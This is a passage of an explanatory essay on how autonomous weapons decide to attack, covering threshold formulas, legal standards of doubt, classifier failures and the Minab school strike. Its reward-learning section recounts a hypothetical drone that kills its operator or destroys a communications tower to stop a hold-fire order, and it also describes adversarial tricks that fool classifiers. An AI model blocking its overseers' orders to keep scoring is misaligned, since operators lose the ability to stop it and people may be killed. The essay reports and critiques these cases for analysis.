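*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that a system following Chow's rule needs to know only which side of a threshold each object's probability falls on, not the exact probability. With a threshold of 0.8, it treats objects at 0.88 and 0.96 the same way. But a weapon's threshold may be 0.999, where small errors in the probability matter a great deal. Among 1,000 objects with a true probability of 0.999, engineers would expect one mistake and would often see none or two, so they would need many thousands of examples with very high scores to tell 0.999 from 0.998 reliably. Their results would also apply only to the test conditions, and Colijn and Podar (2025) note in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even uniforms may change in a long war.

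A weapon could look again to become more certain, but a second look often adds less evidence than the first. Suppose the odds that a vehicle is a tank start even, and one video frame raises them to 3 to 1. If five such frames were independent evidence, the weapon could multiply the odds by 3 for each frame and get 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996. But if the vehicle is a lorry carrying pipes that look like a gun barrel, the pipes will be there in every frame. Five nearly identical frames contain little more evidence than one, so the probability should stay close to 0.75. Elkan describes the same error in naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat each feature of an object as independent evidence and usually produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

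A view from the other side of the vehicle would make the identification more certain. So would a different kind of sensor, since pipes may resemble a gun in a camera image but not in a radar image. An enemy can still fool two sensors at once with a decoy that has the shape and heat of a tank.

### Putting a price on lives

Many people will object that a formula containing *W* and *M* puts a price on a life, which nobody can do. Costs need not be measured in money, as Elkan says, but this only partly answers the objection, because the formula still compares one harm with another.

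Any threshold implies a comparison between the harm of a wrongful attack (*W*) and the harm of a missed engagement (*M*), whether or not anyone writes it down. Solving the formula for the ratio gives *W*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful attack is 9 times as bad as a missed engagement, 0.99 implies 99 times, and 0.999 implies 999 times. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which reported that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists while knowing of the 10% error rate. If officers relied on those lists alone, they were in effect treating the killing of a wrongly marked person as at most nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Writing the ratio down at least allows others to challenge it. The only way to avoid the comparison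 is not to field the weapon, which is what some objectors want.

The objection is stronger when the formula produces a low threshold. Suppose a man might be about to detonate a bomb in a crowd, and planners judge that missing him would be nine times as bad as killing an innocent person. The formula gives a threshold of 0.1, so the weapon would kill a man who is 90% likely to be innocent. The legal scholar Adil Haque rejects such results. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) summarises his view that the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, whatever the stakes. In his view, the certainty required above that minimum rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing someone dangerous who may go on to kill.

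Schmitt and Schauss, both military lawyers, think Haque brings too much moral philosophy into the law. In their formula, an attack is justified when the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the chance of causing it. If every strike destroys what it hits and has the intended effect, this reduces to *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, the same inequality as before. But they insist that nobody should apply the formula mechanically, because commanders can't measure these values precisely. They also decline to name a threshold.

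Designers could combine Haque's minimum with the formula by setting a floor, perhaps well above 0.5, for any object that might be a person or have people in it, and using *W*/(*W* + *M*) only when it gives a higher number. The ship in mid-ocean could still fire at an object with a 1% chance of being a missile if there were no aircraft or boats nearby.

In the formula, ten wrongful attacks also count as exactly ten times as bad as one. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects people to demand far greater competence from an autonomous weapon than from a soldier, because hundreds or thousands of units could repeat the same mistake. A planner could raise *W* to account for this repetition, but would have to guess how many units would make the mistake before anyone noticed.

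### Civilian status in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". It has a similar rule for objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools. Read literally, these rules would forbid every threshold below 1, since a probability of 0.99 leaves some doubt.

States don't read it that way. Schmitt and Schauss report that the British manual gives people the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "reasonable certainty". A 2013 American policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields required "near certainty", both about the target and that no non-combatants would be hurt. None of these phrases comes with a number. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military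 Targeting* argues that the law alone may require nearly as much certainty in the situations the 2013 policy covered.

The United States has not joined the protocol, and until July 2023 the Pentagon denied in its Law of War Manual that any presumption of civilian status existed. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, but they may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. Critics prefer the old position. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) cites the earlier manual's reasoning that a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and would probably put civilians at greater risk. Fighters would presumably try harder to look like civilians if they benefited from it.

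In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Michael Schmitt welcomes the change but argues that no single threshold can express the law, because an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. His objection is a serious problem for a weapon with one threshold fixed at the factory, but less so for the formula, whose threshold already falls as *M* rises.

The presumption also affects how a weapon may use base rates. Suppose intelligence suggests that 995 of every 1,000 vehicles on a certain road are military. A weapon with a threshold of 0.99 could attack any vehicle there without examining it, because the base rate alone exceeds the threshold. The presumption arguably forbids this, because otherwise it would not protect the driver of the one ambulance on the road. A designer could therefore require positive evidence about each object, such as a visible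 gun turret, as well as a high probability.

Legal scholars have also proposed different standards for different kinds of target. Geoffrey Corn, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, borrows his standards from American rules on police searches. He would accept "reasonable suspicion" for soldiers and military equipment, "probable cause" for objects civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. A single weapon could apply these standards by using a separate threshold for each category.

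### Who sets the threshold

Engineers often make the first choice, sometimes without seeing it as a choice about lives. They select the training data, which fixes the base rate built into the scores, and they may keep a default threshold or have to rank targets. In January 2026 a Swedish test drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People had set the parameters before the drone took off, including the ranking by value, which is partly a judgment about *M*.

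In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher describe three times when people could set the level of doubt at which a weapon holds fire: during development, just before launch, or by remote control during the mission. If the level is fixed during development, the commander must decide whether it is reasonable for the place where the weapon will fight, and not use the weapon there if it isn't. If the level is adjustable, they suggest that people could set it higher on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area.

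That advice needs care. Heavy fighting may raise *M*, which is a good reason to lower the threshold, but it may also raise *p*, because more of the objects in the area are targets. If the software has already corrected the scores for the new base rate, a commander who lowers the threshold because there are more enemies counts the same fact twice.

Any setting also becomes less reliable over time. *Out of the Loop* gives the example of a weapon that relies on a study of daily life in its target area. If people there have changed their routines since the last update, the commander is less able to predict what the weapon will attack, and the decision to use it becomes harder to justify.

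Political leaders and senior commanders set the outer limits on force through rules of engagement, which tell troops when, where, how and against whom they may use it. *Out of the Loop* compares a weapon's thresholds to these rules, which can be stricter than the law, and expects the thresholds to be high because no person is in the loop. But leaders can also loosen the rules. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, the Trump administration gave American commanders more freedom in 2025 to order strikes outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people they could target. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses the Pentagon of deliberately weakening civilian protections, including by removing senior military lawyers.

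Some soldiers given looser rules may still hesitate before an attack that looks wrong to them, but a lower threshold would take effect in every weapon that received the update. Lowering the tank detector's threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 would let it attack two or three more tanks, but would raise its wrongful attacks from about one to about ten per 1,000 objects.

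## Why machine learning makes a weapon's decisions hard to predict

Engineers measure a weapon's error rates in tests, but the rates can be very different in combat. This was already true of weapons with hand-written rules, such as the Patriot at Dhahran. A trained classifier makes the problem worse because it learns from data how to turn sensor readings into a score, so engineers can't consult a hand-written rule to predict how the weapon will treat an unfamiliar object.

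### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs its task correctly over many uses, while predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. A detector that classifies 990 of every 1,000 vehicles correctly is fairly reliable, but a commander can't tell from that figure whether it will misclassify the lorry now crossing the bridge. A weapon can also be predictable in general but unreliable, like a torpedo that always runs straight but often fails to explode.

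The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) also distinguishes knowing how a weapon works from knowing what will happen when someone uses it in a given place. A landmine goes off when something above a certain weight presses on it. This mechanism is easy to understand and may work nearly every time, but the person who lays the mine doesn't know who will step on it or when.

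A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had the same gap. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, its operators sent it towards a petrol station and its software picked the exact object to attack, most likely some propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded nearby. Ukrainian officials could tell from the recovered code what types of object it was looking for, but nobody could have used that to predict where it would come down. The deaths resulted from the miss, not from a classification error, so even perfect recognition might not have prevented them.

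Predictability also depends on who is using the weapon and where. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that it is not a fixed quality that can be measured once. A crew that has trained with a ship's gun for years may foresee its behaviour at sea better than a new crew could in a busy harbour. The ICRC adds that air and sea are simpler surroundings than land, which is one reason an aircraft's autopilot is easier to make predictable than a self-driving car.

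UNIDIR (2021) describes the failures that remain as "known unknowns", which are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. A commander can be certain that some attacks will go wrong without knowing which ones. Spazian and her co-authors point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable for a fault that nobody could specifically foresee, even though it was foreseeable that some faults would occur.

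### Conditions that differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. A changed base rate is a mild form, and engineers can correct the model's scores for it if tanks and lorries still look as they did in the training data. If fog, a new camera or a different viewing angle also changes their appearance, no simple correction will help.

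Ordinary tests can easily miss this. Colijn and Podar explain that engineers commonly split one data set at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If all the images show missiles from the side on clear days, the test images do too, and a good result is weak evidence that the classifier will recognize missiles seen from above or in rain.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program became much less accurate when its test conditions changed. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, the program performed well under ideal conditions, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above, and its accuracy fell to about 25%.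 The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the test doesn't show which change caused the drop. The general who described the test also gave only rough figures.

Developers of self-driving cars fill gaps in their training data by collecting more. Armed forces may have plenty of satellite pictures of an enemy's missile launchers but hardly any from other angles, and they can't send people to take them. They can generate artificial images instead, but the ICRC warns that a simulation is limited by its designer's knowledge of which conditions matter.

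Weather alone can greatly affect a system's accuracy. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, it identified fewer than 30%. These figures come from 2024 Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites. Maven advises people and is not an autonomous weapon, and vision models have improved a great deal since then, but its results show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in fog. If one test image in 20 shows fog, its overall score is about 92%. In a month when half its sightings are in fog, it is right about 63% of the time.

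### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Training favours any pattern that separates the categories in the training images, even one unrelated to the objects. The ICRC gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which might fail to recognise a cat on the floor or classify an empty chair as a cat.

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers, including a husky in snow that it classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow that it classified as a husky. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the researchers highlighted the parts of the pictures that had most influenced its answers, only three did.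 The students had studied machine learning, so experience alone doesn't keep people from trusting a flawed classifier.

A target detector can also learn to rely on something that happens to appear alongside the target in its training images. A tank detector might rely on the churned mud around the tanks, do well in tests on similar images, and then give a high score to a tractor in a muddy field and a low one to a tank on a motorway, causing both wrongful attacks and missed engagements. Computer scientists tell a story about an army program that seemed to recognise tanks but had really learned to recognise cloudy skies, because someone had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days. Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, so it is best treated as a parable.

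### High scores for unfamiliar objects

These errors would matter less if classifiers gave low confidence scores to objects they had not learned to recognise, since the weapon would then hold fire or refer the decision to a person. But the average confidence of the Air Force's program stayed at about 90% while its accuracy was 25%. If the same were true of a weapon with a confidence threshold just below 90%, about three in every four of its attacks would hit the wrong thing.

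The softmax formula helps explain why an unusual object can get a high score. The formula turned raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 into a tank score of 0.84. If an unusual object activates the same patterns twice as strongly, the raw scores become 8, 4 and 2, and the tank score rises to 0.98, although the object may look no more like a tank. In many common networks, the raw scores keep growing as an input moves further from the training data, so the strangest objects can get the highest scores, and a separate monitor would be needed to detect them.

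Recent models are also poor at estimating their own accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. The researchers showed each model two examples of a type of visual question and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. The average prediction was about 84, whether the model had answered both, one or neither of the examples correctly.

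In the same study, a model's predictions identified the harder of two types of question in 52% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and in 58% to 68% with other sets of examples. The average performance of the other models identified it in 94% of pairs. An engineer who wants to know where a model will fail should therefore consult the records of similar models before the model's own predictions.

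### Deliberate deception

In war, an enemy will try to cause these mistakes. The ICRC describes experiments in which small stickers made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern that made a classifier identify it as a rifle, although a person would still see a turtle. They reported in a 2018 paper that the classifier identified it as a rifle in 82% of their photographs and correctly recognised the turtle in only 2%.

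Those figures are out of date because classifiers have changed. The researchers also knew the internal workings of the classifier they attacked, which an enemy might not, and an object that fools one classifier may not fool another. Still, the experiment showed that a detail people would ignore can determine a classifier's answer.

Ordinary camouflage also interferes with automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a 2026 interview with Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when the enemy's equipment is in the open. A decoy placed near civilians could cause a wrongful attack rather than a missed engagement.

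Deception also makes past error rates less useful. If a classifier makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 test images, a commander could reasonably accept it if mistakes happened only by chance. But an enemy who discovers the mistake will reproduce it as often as possible, so it may become the classifier's most common error in battle.

### Goals that reward the wrong behaviour

In reinforcement learning, engineers give a program a score, called a reward, instead of correct answers to imitate. The program tries many actions, usually in a simulation, and gradually favours those that raise the score. It may find a way to raise it that the engineers never imagined. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that was rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which reduced the contact to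 zero.

The best-known military example is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe it as real at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023. In his account, quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, a drone that earned points for destroying its targets killed its operator for getting in the way of its objective. He said that when the Air Force trained the drone not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it.

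Hamilton then said that he had misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's correction of 2 June 2023, which describes the story as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a fuller version, in which Hamilton added, "We've never run that experiment", though he considered the outcome plausible. People still repeat the story as fact, and the gaming site Geek Native reported it as a "revelation".

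A thought experiment can't show how often something happens, but readers can check its reasoning. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for obeying an order to hold fire. It can then gain 10 points by doing anything that keeps the order from arriving. Deducting 100 points for harming the operator would discourage one way of doing this, but the drone could still destroy the communications tower that relays the order. Awarding 10 points for obeying would remove the incentive to block the order, but the drone might then score well by behaving so badly that the operator kept telling it to stop.

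The drone would also have to discover these tricks in training, so the simulation would need to include an operator and a tower that it could attack. When the ICRC reviewed the field in 2019, real-world robots such as self-driving cars generally used written rules for their decisions and machine learning only for vision. A weapon built that way isn't pursuing a reward when it flies. Colijn and Podar describe a hypothetical weapon that attacks fireworks because it earned its reward for reducing the sound of gunfire. Their example, like the drone, is a warning about weapons whose decision to attack comes from training.

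### Learning after deployment

Most AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them. A continual learning system keeps adjusting its weights as new data arrives, which could help a weapon adapt to an enemy's new vehicles or camouflage. But the weapon in use then differs somewhat from the one people tested.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it extremist remarks, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. An enemy could similarly influence what a learning weapon observes, as Ayeza Areej warns in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

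Weapons pose a further difficulty because they rarely get feedback on whether their decisions were correct. Some drones have no contact with their users. Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), which relays an interview in New Scientist, describes a trial in which a Ukrainian unit launched ten drones towards the front line to search for targets with no link or video. Piloted drones then found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry, and people concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. If such a drone treated every object it hit as a correctly identified target, each wrongful attack would make the next one more likely.

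Areej argues that certification loses much of its meaning if a system keeps changing, because a certificate applies to one version under stated conditions. She cites the Ukrainian trial and the Zaporizhzhia attack as signs that people are giving up control of targeting, but says neither involved a weapon that was learning from the battlefield.

Designers can avoid this danger by freezing the model's weights before use and testing each update before anyone installs it. The weapon then adapts more slowly to a changing enemy, so it probably misses more engagements. Testing may also fall behind. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that if engineers retrain a model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

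### How vision models perform in 2026

Many of these experiments are years old, and the best models now outperform people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement. On questions about how objects are placed relative to one another, such as which is closer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance limit, such as how many objects are near another, the figures were 85.6% and 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

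A model can have high average accuracy and still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every repeated try in 85.8% of groups.

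Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. The exam was deliberately built from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so its error rates overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. The gap between how often a model succeeds on one try and how often it succeeds on every try is more informative for a weapon, which may see the same bus from many angles and must not attack it from any of them.

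*EarthRecord* (2026) shows that inconsistency is only part of the trouble. Its researchers asked models 226 questions about satellite images and other records of land use, three times each:

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

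Taking the majority answer from three runs would raise Opus 5.5's accuracy only from about 89% to 90% and leave Astra's at 81%. When the stronger models fail, they mostly fail the same way each time. Repetition can't correct such errors, though their consistency makes them easier to find in testing.

None of these exams tested weapon software. A drone that works without a link has to carry its own computer, which can't run the largest models, so it may perform more like the models in the lower rows of the table. But engineers can train a small model for just a few types of target, and it might do better at that task than a general model of the same size.

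### Is opacity the real danger?

A trained network is opaque, meaning that people can't see how it gets from an input to an output. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in practice if it has too many weights for anyone to examine, and opaque in principle if even an expert with unlimited time wouldn't know what its learned patterns mean. They think nearly all models trained on large data sets are both.

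Colijn and Podar conclude from this that people cannot control or measure what they do not understand. Part of that is wrong. Testers measured the accuracy of the Air Force's program without understanding its inner workings, and people used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) distinguishes the demand that AI do what people expect from the demand that people be able to understand why it does so. It is easy to understand why a landmine explodes, but its effects are so unpredictable that most states have banned anti-personnel mines. A classifier that recognises submarines in deep water may be much easier to predict, even if its workings are opaque, because there is little else there to attack.

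The worst errors can also happen without an opaque machine. On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times cites reports that the military had set the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, a mistake that was easy to understand but that nobody caught in time.

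Opacity makes it hard to reason about untested cases. If a gun follows a written rule to fire at anything above a certain speed, an engineer can work out without testing that it will ignore a slow balloon. If the gun uses a trained classifier instead, the engineer has to think of balloons as a possible case and then test them. Wood and Rebera argue that users who don't know which mistakes are possible can't restrict a weapon to places where those mistakes wouldn't matter. This is a good reason to distrust opaque weapons in varied surroundings such as towns, but a much weaker one in the deep sea.

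Commanders can't inspect a soldier's brain either, but soldiers' mistakes are usually familiar. In FlowBench, people were right on only 54% of questions about which object was closer when the scene had changed, and every wrong answer had been correct before the change. Most readers can imagine making that mistake. Commanders know that tired or frightened people see threats that aren't there, and can rotate them or order them to wait. Classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, such as identifying a cat as a football. But familiar mistakes aren't necessarily rare, and a machine that made fewer but stranger ones might still kill fewer civilians.

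People can also explain themselves. A soldier who shot a farmer can say that he mistook a spade for a rifle, and his unit can then change its training. His explanation may be false, since people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it, but investigators can question him and compare his answers with other evidence. Researchers can extract partial explanations from a classifier, and the wolf experiment suggests that these help people spot bad cues before anyone relies on the system. An explanation obtained after an attack may still protect other people.

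Legal opinion is unsettled on whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome, a question the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises. The basic legal test for an indiscriminate weapon is whether its user can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. A weapon whose process nobody can explain could in theory pass, but its user would need very good evidence of how it behaves.

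The last difference is that weapons can be copies of one another. A thousand soldiers who see the same odd-looking lorry will not all make the same mistake, but a thousand drones with identical weights might, and could do so at the same time. The advantage of copies is that engineers who find a flaw in one drone can correct it in all of them. Buying drones from several companies may add less variety than it seems, because other models' results predicted each model's weaknesses so well.

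Wood and Rebera believe that trained human judgement can make up for much of this opacity. Their best example is a program that flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person who then looks at the video and lets him go. With an autonomous weapon, nobody checks the target this way, so a commander has to use that judgement earlier, when deciding where to send the weapon. People develop such judgement by seeing how their earlier decisions turned out. The unit that launched the ten Ukrainian drones had no video, so it could learn only from what the piloted drones found afterwards.

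## Recognising people and things that must not be attacked

A classifier that never mistook a farmer for a soldier could still cause wrongful attacks, because the law also protects some soldiers. A soldier who has just surrendered still wears his uniform, and his rifle may be at his feet. Better recognition of soldiers would only make the classifier more confident that he is one. To hold fire, the weapon would have to detect his surrender and have a rule against attacking him.

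### Surrender, injury and context

Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, the legal term for "out of the fight". This includes soldiers who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender and those who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

It is hard to tell from the air whether a soldier is legally protected from attack. A soldier lying still in a field may be wounded, dead, asleep or taking aim. The law protects him if he is wounded and helpless but not if he is asleep, and he may look the same in a thermal image either way. Watching for longer might show which he is, but a small drone has only minutes of battery left.

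Surrender has no single agreed signal. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns, and the sailors watching the video understood that they were surrendering. Software would have to learn from examples to recognise surrender, which might be signalled by a cloth, raised hands or a slow crawl out of a trench. A soldier trying to surrender would have to guess which of these signals the weapon could recognise. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes a similar problem in policing. A person who doesn't know how to behave in front of an armed machine may show fear, and the machine may classify that fear as a threat.

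The protocol protects people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise "in the circumstances", as out of the fight. On its own, that phrase could give designers an incentive to fit a cheap camera, because an attacker could not be expected to recognise a raised hand that the camera doesn't show. The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target removes most of this incentive, because it also applies to the choice of weapon.

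Human Rights Watch doubts that software could ever read such cues as well as a person can, because software lacks emotions and knowledge of the local culture. The argument is strongest when fighters wear no uniform and only their intentions distinguish them from civilians. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and a villager would probably know which. The argument is weaker for raised hands, a visible pattern that a program could learn to recognise without having emotions.

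Proportionality depends even more on context. The organisation quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who thought robots were good at quantitative questions but poor at the qualitative ones that human life often raises. A program can estimate how far a blast will reach, but it can't determine from a camera image how many people are in a cellar, let alone whether the military advantage justifies the risk to them.

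People can also recognise a surrender and attack anyway. According to an American military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a helicopter crew in Iraq reported in 2007 that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer wrongly advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them.

### How Arkin's ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in 2007 that designers should build the rules into the weapon. His "ethical governor" is a separate component between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. He took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine from running too fast. The component works roughly as follows:

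1. The targeting software proposes an attack. Permission to fire is off by default.
2. The governor collects the evidence that the rules refer to, such as the type of target, its location, what stands nearby and how certain the identification is.
3. It checks the prohibitions, which engineers have written in a logical form from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack.
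4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order for this mission that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, it blocks the attack, even though nothing forbids it.
5. It compares the available weapons and aiming points, estimates the harm each would do to civilians and looks for a combination that is effective without causing excessive harm. It gives permission to fire only if it finds one.

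No list of prohibitions will ever be complete, so without the fourth step the weapon could attack anything the list left out. That step requires an obligation to attack, so an object nobody thought about, such as a combine harvester, is off limits unless the classifier mistakes it for a listed target.

Arkin's team tried the governor in a simulation based on a real decision. In 2006 American forces in Afghanistan watched about 190 Taliban fighters through a drone's camera and held fire because the men were standing in a cemetery, apparently at a funeral. The governor blocked the simulated attack for the same reason, which it could do because someone had marked the cemetery on its map.

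### Could a machine be more restrained than a soldier?

Arkin claims only that such a weapon might one day obey the law of war more often than soldiers do, not that it would be perfect. His main reason is that a machine needn't protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't slow down, because waiting another two seconds could kill him. A robot can wait, though its army would lose some money if it were blown up. It also wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need, and others may have done so without admitting it.

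Human Rights Watch accepts that machines wouldn't act from fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack the reluctance to kill that most people feel, and the compassion that can lead a soldier to spare someone he could lawfully shoot. Both effects are real, and nobody has measured which is larger. The balance probably varies with the unit and the war. Replacing well-trained troops under little pressure with machines may remove more compassion than anger, while replacing exhausted troops who have just lost friends may remove more anger.

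The advantage of not needing to survive matters most for a ground robot at a checkpoint. A car on the road doesn't endanger a drone high above it or the pilot of a remotely controlled one, so replacing that pilot with software removes little fear. Waiting helps only if it reveals something new, and another two seconds may show that a car is braking but won't show who is in the back.

The strongest objection concerns the governor's second step. Every rule needs facts as inputs. "Do not attack a person who is surrendering" is easy to write as a logical statement, but the governor can apply it only if another part of the weapon reports that a person is surrendering. If a man is surrendering but the classifier reports only "soldier, 0.99", the governor will find an obligation and no prohibition, and will permit an attack that kills him even though it has applied its rules correctly.

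Engineers could reverse the burden of proof, so that the governor blocks an attack unless the sensors establish that a soldier is neither surrendering nor wounded. This is closer to the legal presumption in favour of civilians, but it would replace many wrongful attacks with failures to attack lawful targets. Most soldiers in a battle are partly hidden, and a camera image of a helmet above a wall doesn't show what the soldier's hands are doing. A weapon with this rule might hardly ever fire at people. Many critics would welcome that, but few armies would buy such a weapon.

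Arkin's design therefore works best for protected sites that don't move and have been listed, such as cemeteries, dams and hospitals, which can be marked on a map. Even these sites are at risk if the map is wrong. Arkin has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can meet the standard he sets.

### The school at Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iran puts the death toll at 168, and there is no final count.

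The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when the war began.

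These details come from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to reporters. Separately, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* adds that American forces had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. The mission called the strike reckless and found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. The US government rejects the mission's findings and has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

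The Minab strike was a failure of outdated intelligence rather than misrecognition, in which a person or program looks at a school and classifies it as a barracks. The label in the database had apparently been correct years earlier, but it stayed the same after the building changed. The missiles went where people had sent them, so a better camera or classifier on the missile would have made no difference unless someone had also designed the missile to check whether its coordinates still marked a valid target.

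AI played a part in the planning, but the evidence supports only a limited account of it. Planners entered the site into the targeting software Maven along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes, and the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. On this evidence, the software quickly carried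 an old human error into the recommended targets, and nobody corrected it.

The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

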